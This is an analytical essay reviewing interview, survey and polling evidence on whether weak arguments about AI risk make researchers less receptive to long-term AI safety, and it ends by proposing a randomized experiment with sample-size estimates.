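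The clearest hostility in Trötzmüller's interviews was towards the people making the case for long-term safety. One interviewee said that the AI safety community looked like a cult around Yudkowsky. Another had grown suspicious of effective altruism because AI researchers in it were asking for large sums for their own field. This interviewee became more positive after meeting effective altruists who did not benefit from the money. A third asked for the technical details of the research and did not want "to read short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky any more". Trötzmüller does not report anyone turning against long-term safety because of an argument about bias or privacy.

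His sample could easily have missed such people, since anyone the subject had driven out of effective altruism probably would not have seen the invitation. He also did not count how often each objection came up, so a complaint in his list may come from one person or many.

A commenter on the post had once been sceptical of the risk but later came to accept it. At the time, Yudkowsky's stories had not persuaded the commenter, partly because they did not use the concepts of machine learning, and most people the commenter knew who understood the technology were not worried. The commenter thought Cotra's essay would have worked better. But that essay was one of the least popular in Gates and Burns's study, which suggests that the best introduction for a curious effective altruist may be a bad one for a working researcher.

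### Beliefs before and after an argument

The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer to an experiment on sceptics. Field recruited 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. Before and after reading, they rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which Field took from common objections in Gates's interviews.

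One group read a short piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The second read Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, and the third read part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid story about AI in the near future. As a baseline, the fourth read a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants responded best to Russell's piece. On average, they were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk after reading, but neither this change nor the differences between the groups were statistically significant.

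Field suggests that experts have stable worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the sample was too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. With groups of that size, a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. That is almost twice the foot-in-the-door effect that Ferguson and colleagues found. Field could therefore have missed a moderate increase in concern or a moderate backlash.

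Participants found some of the arguments weak. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph. Field did not give them a better argument or contact them again later, so these complaints are not evidence that they became less open. The *Wired* article was about a near-term harm but didn't connect it to extinction, so it wasn't a test of a weak bridging argument either.

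Before reading, 43 per cent of the survey's participants agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Yet 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Many of the doubters may never have met a proper case for long-term risk, and if so, a weak argument can't have put them off. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation would also arise if people who are already worried read more about the subject, or if those who found their first reading silly read no further. That last possibility is the repulsion claim, and a survey taken at a single time can't distinguish it from the others.

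AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a larger but rougher test on the American public. In four polls, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked roughly 570 people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one short argument and gave a second estimate.

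In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The real arguments raised estimates by only about 1.3 percentage points on average. People who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers, especially with a slider, so some of the roughly 75 people who became less worried after reading a case for worry may not have been reacting to the arguments. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the numbers who raised and lowered their estimates about one time in fifteen.

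One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling reason to think AI might threaten humanity. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. These ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an argument persuaded people, let alone whether it made them less open.

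In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The direction reversed after AI Impacts removed the counterarguments. A lecturer who presents objections fairly may therefore leave an audience less worried, at least for a few minutes. This would not mean the lecturer had put them off, because they would have heard reasons on both sides and might trust the lecturer more next time.

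The other arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), and one of them starts from present systems. Developers produce today's AI by repeatedly adjusting random systems until they behave as desired, without understanding how they work. This lack of understanding makes unwanted effects more likely, so powerful systems could cause a catastrophe. This argument resembles the step from a biased hiring model to a dangerous AI, and AI Impacts listed a similar objection. Even if not understanding a system makes harm more likely, it doesn't follow that the harm would be large enough to threaten humanity.

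The argument from present systems was among the worst at raising people's estimates. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, such as the claim that AI would give more people access to dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile agent came next. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter plausibly attributed this to the experts it cited, who put the risk at around 5 per cent, lower than many participants' own estimates. About 45 people read each argument, so the exact order could easily change in another poll. Still, AI Impacts had judged the argument from present systems to be one of the weaker ones beforehand, and the result does not support the hope that such an argument will persuade people because it sounds concrete.

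### Whether researchers have become more or less worried

Researchers have become more concerned about catastrophe from AI. If hearing more weak arguments were driving large numbers of them away, we might expect their concern to have fallen. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest of AI Impacts' large surveys of researchers, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. In answers pooled across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

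This is weak evidence against the repulsion claim. AI improved a great deal between the surveys, which could have raised concern more than bad arguments lowered it. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed the answers of 1,580. Researchers who were sick of the subject may have ignored the invitation. The survey also didn't show researchers any arguments, so we can't tell from it why anyone became more or less worried.

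The audience has also changed since Gates's 2022 interviews, when 30 of the 97 researchers said at some point that AGI would never happen. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, in which only 3.9 per cent thought AGI impossible and 22.3 per cent thought it already existed. The samples and definitions differ, but a speaker today probably spends less time arguing that AGI is possible. Most researchers in the 2026 survey thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and how it might affect society, much like the interviewees who had worried more about misuse. A study of which arguments put researchers off in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to what would put them off now.

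### An experiment that would test the repulsion claim

To test whether a weak argument puts people off a later strong one, researchers would have to compare people who read both with people who read only the strong one. The weak text could argue that because today's classifiers are biased, tomorrow's AI may destroy us. The strong text could argue directly from what companies are trying to build and how such systems might behave, without mentioning bias. Researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups and use unrelated articles to keep the amount of reading the same.

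| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither argument | Unrelated article | Unrelated article |
| Weak only | Weak near-term argument | Unrelated article |
| Strong only | Unrelated article | Strong direct argument |
| Weak, then strong | Weak near-term argument | Strong direct argument |
| Strong, then weak | Strong direct argument | Weak near-term argument |

Independent judges would first have to agree that the premises of the weak text give little support to its conclusion. Picking a text that annoys people would not be enough, since an annoying text may still make a good argument. Participants would then rate how well each text supported its conclusion and estimate the risk from AI. Those answers would show who found the argument weak and who stayed unconvinced of the risk.

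Several months later, the researchers would send everyone a new argument and offer them a free place on a course or an hour with an AI safety researcher. Accepting takes time, so it is a better sign of openness than a rating. If people who had read the weak text before the strong one accepted less often than those who had read only the strong one, the weak text would have made them less open. If that drop disappeared when the strong text came first, this would fit the idea that listeners treat the first argument they hear as the best available. If people who had read only the weak text accepted more often than those who had read neither, even a bad near-term argument would have made people more open to long-term AI safety.

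A sixth group could read an equally weak argument that didn't mention present harms. Without this group, the researchers could not tell whether people responded badly to the weak argument about bias because it was weak or because it was about bias. To study people who leave the field, the researchers would also have to recruit people already on their way into it, such as applicants to a safety fellowship, and check a year or two later whether they were still working on the problem.

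The experiment would need many participants. Suppose that 30 per cent of those who read only the strong text would accept the offer, and that reading the weak text first would cut this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 300 people in each of the five groups above, or 1,500 in total. About 10 per cent of the experts Field emailed took part, and 78 per cent of those reached the final part of the survey. At those rates, the researchers would have to invite about 19,000 people, nearly as many as AI Impacts did, and more if participants dropped out before the follow-up.

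A smaller version, with about 600 people, could compare only two groups: one that reads the strong text and one that reads the weak text followed by the strong one. But that would not test whether careful people react worse than others. If the weak text put off careful people by 10 points and had no effect on the rest, and half of the participants were careful, the researchers would need about 2,400 people across those two groups to detect the difference. They would also have to measure carefulness before anyone read the texts, for example by asking participants to find flaws in arguments about an unrelated subject.

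The researchers would also have to decide when to tell participants that one of the texts had been chosen for its weakness. Telling them on the first day would undo much of the effect the researchers wanted to measure, but waiting until the follow-up would leave some participants believing for months that the weak text was the best argument for AI safety.
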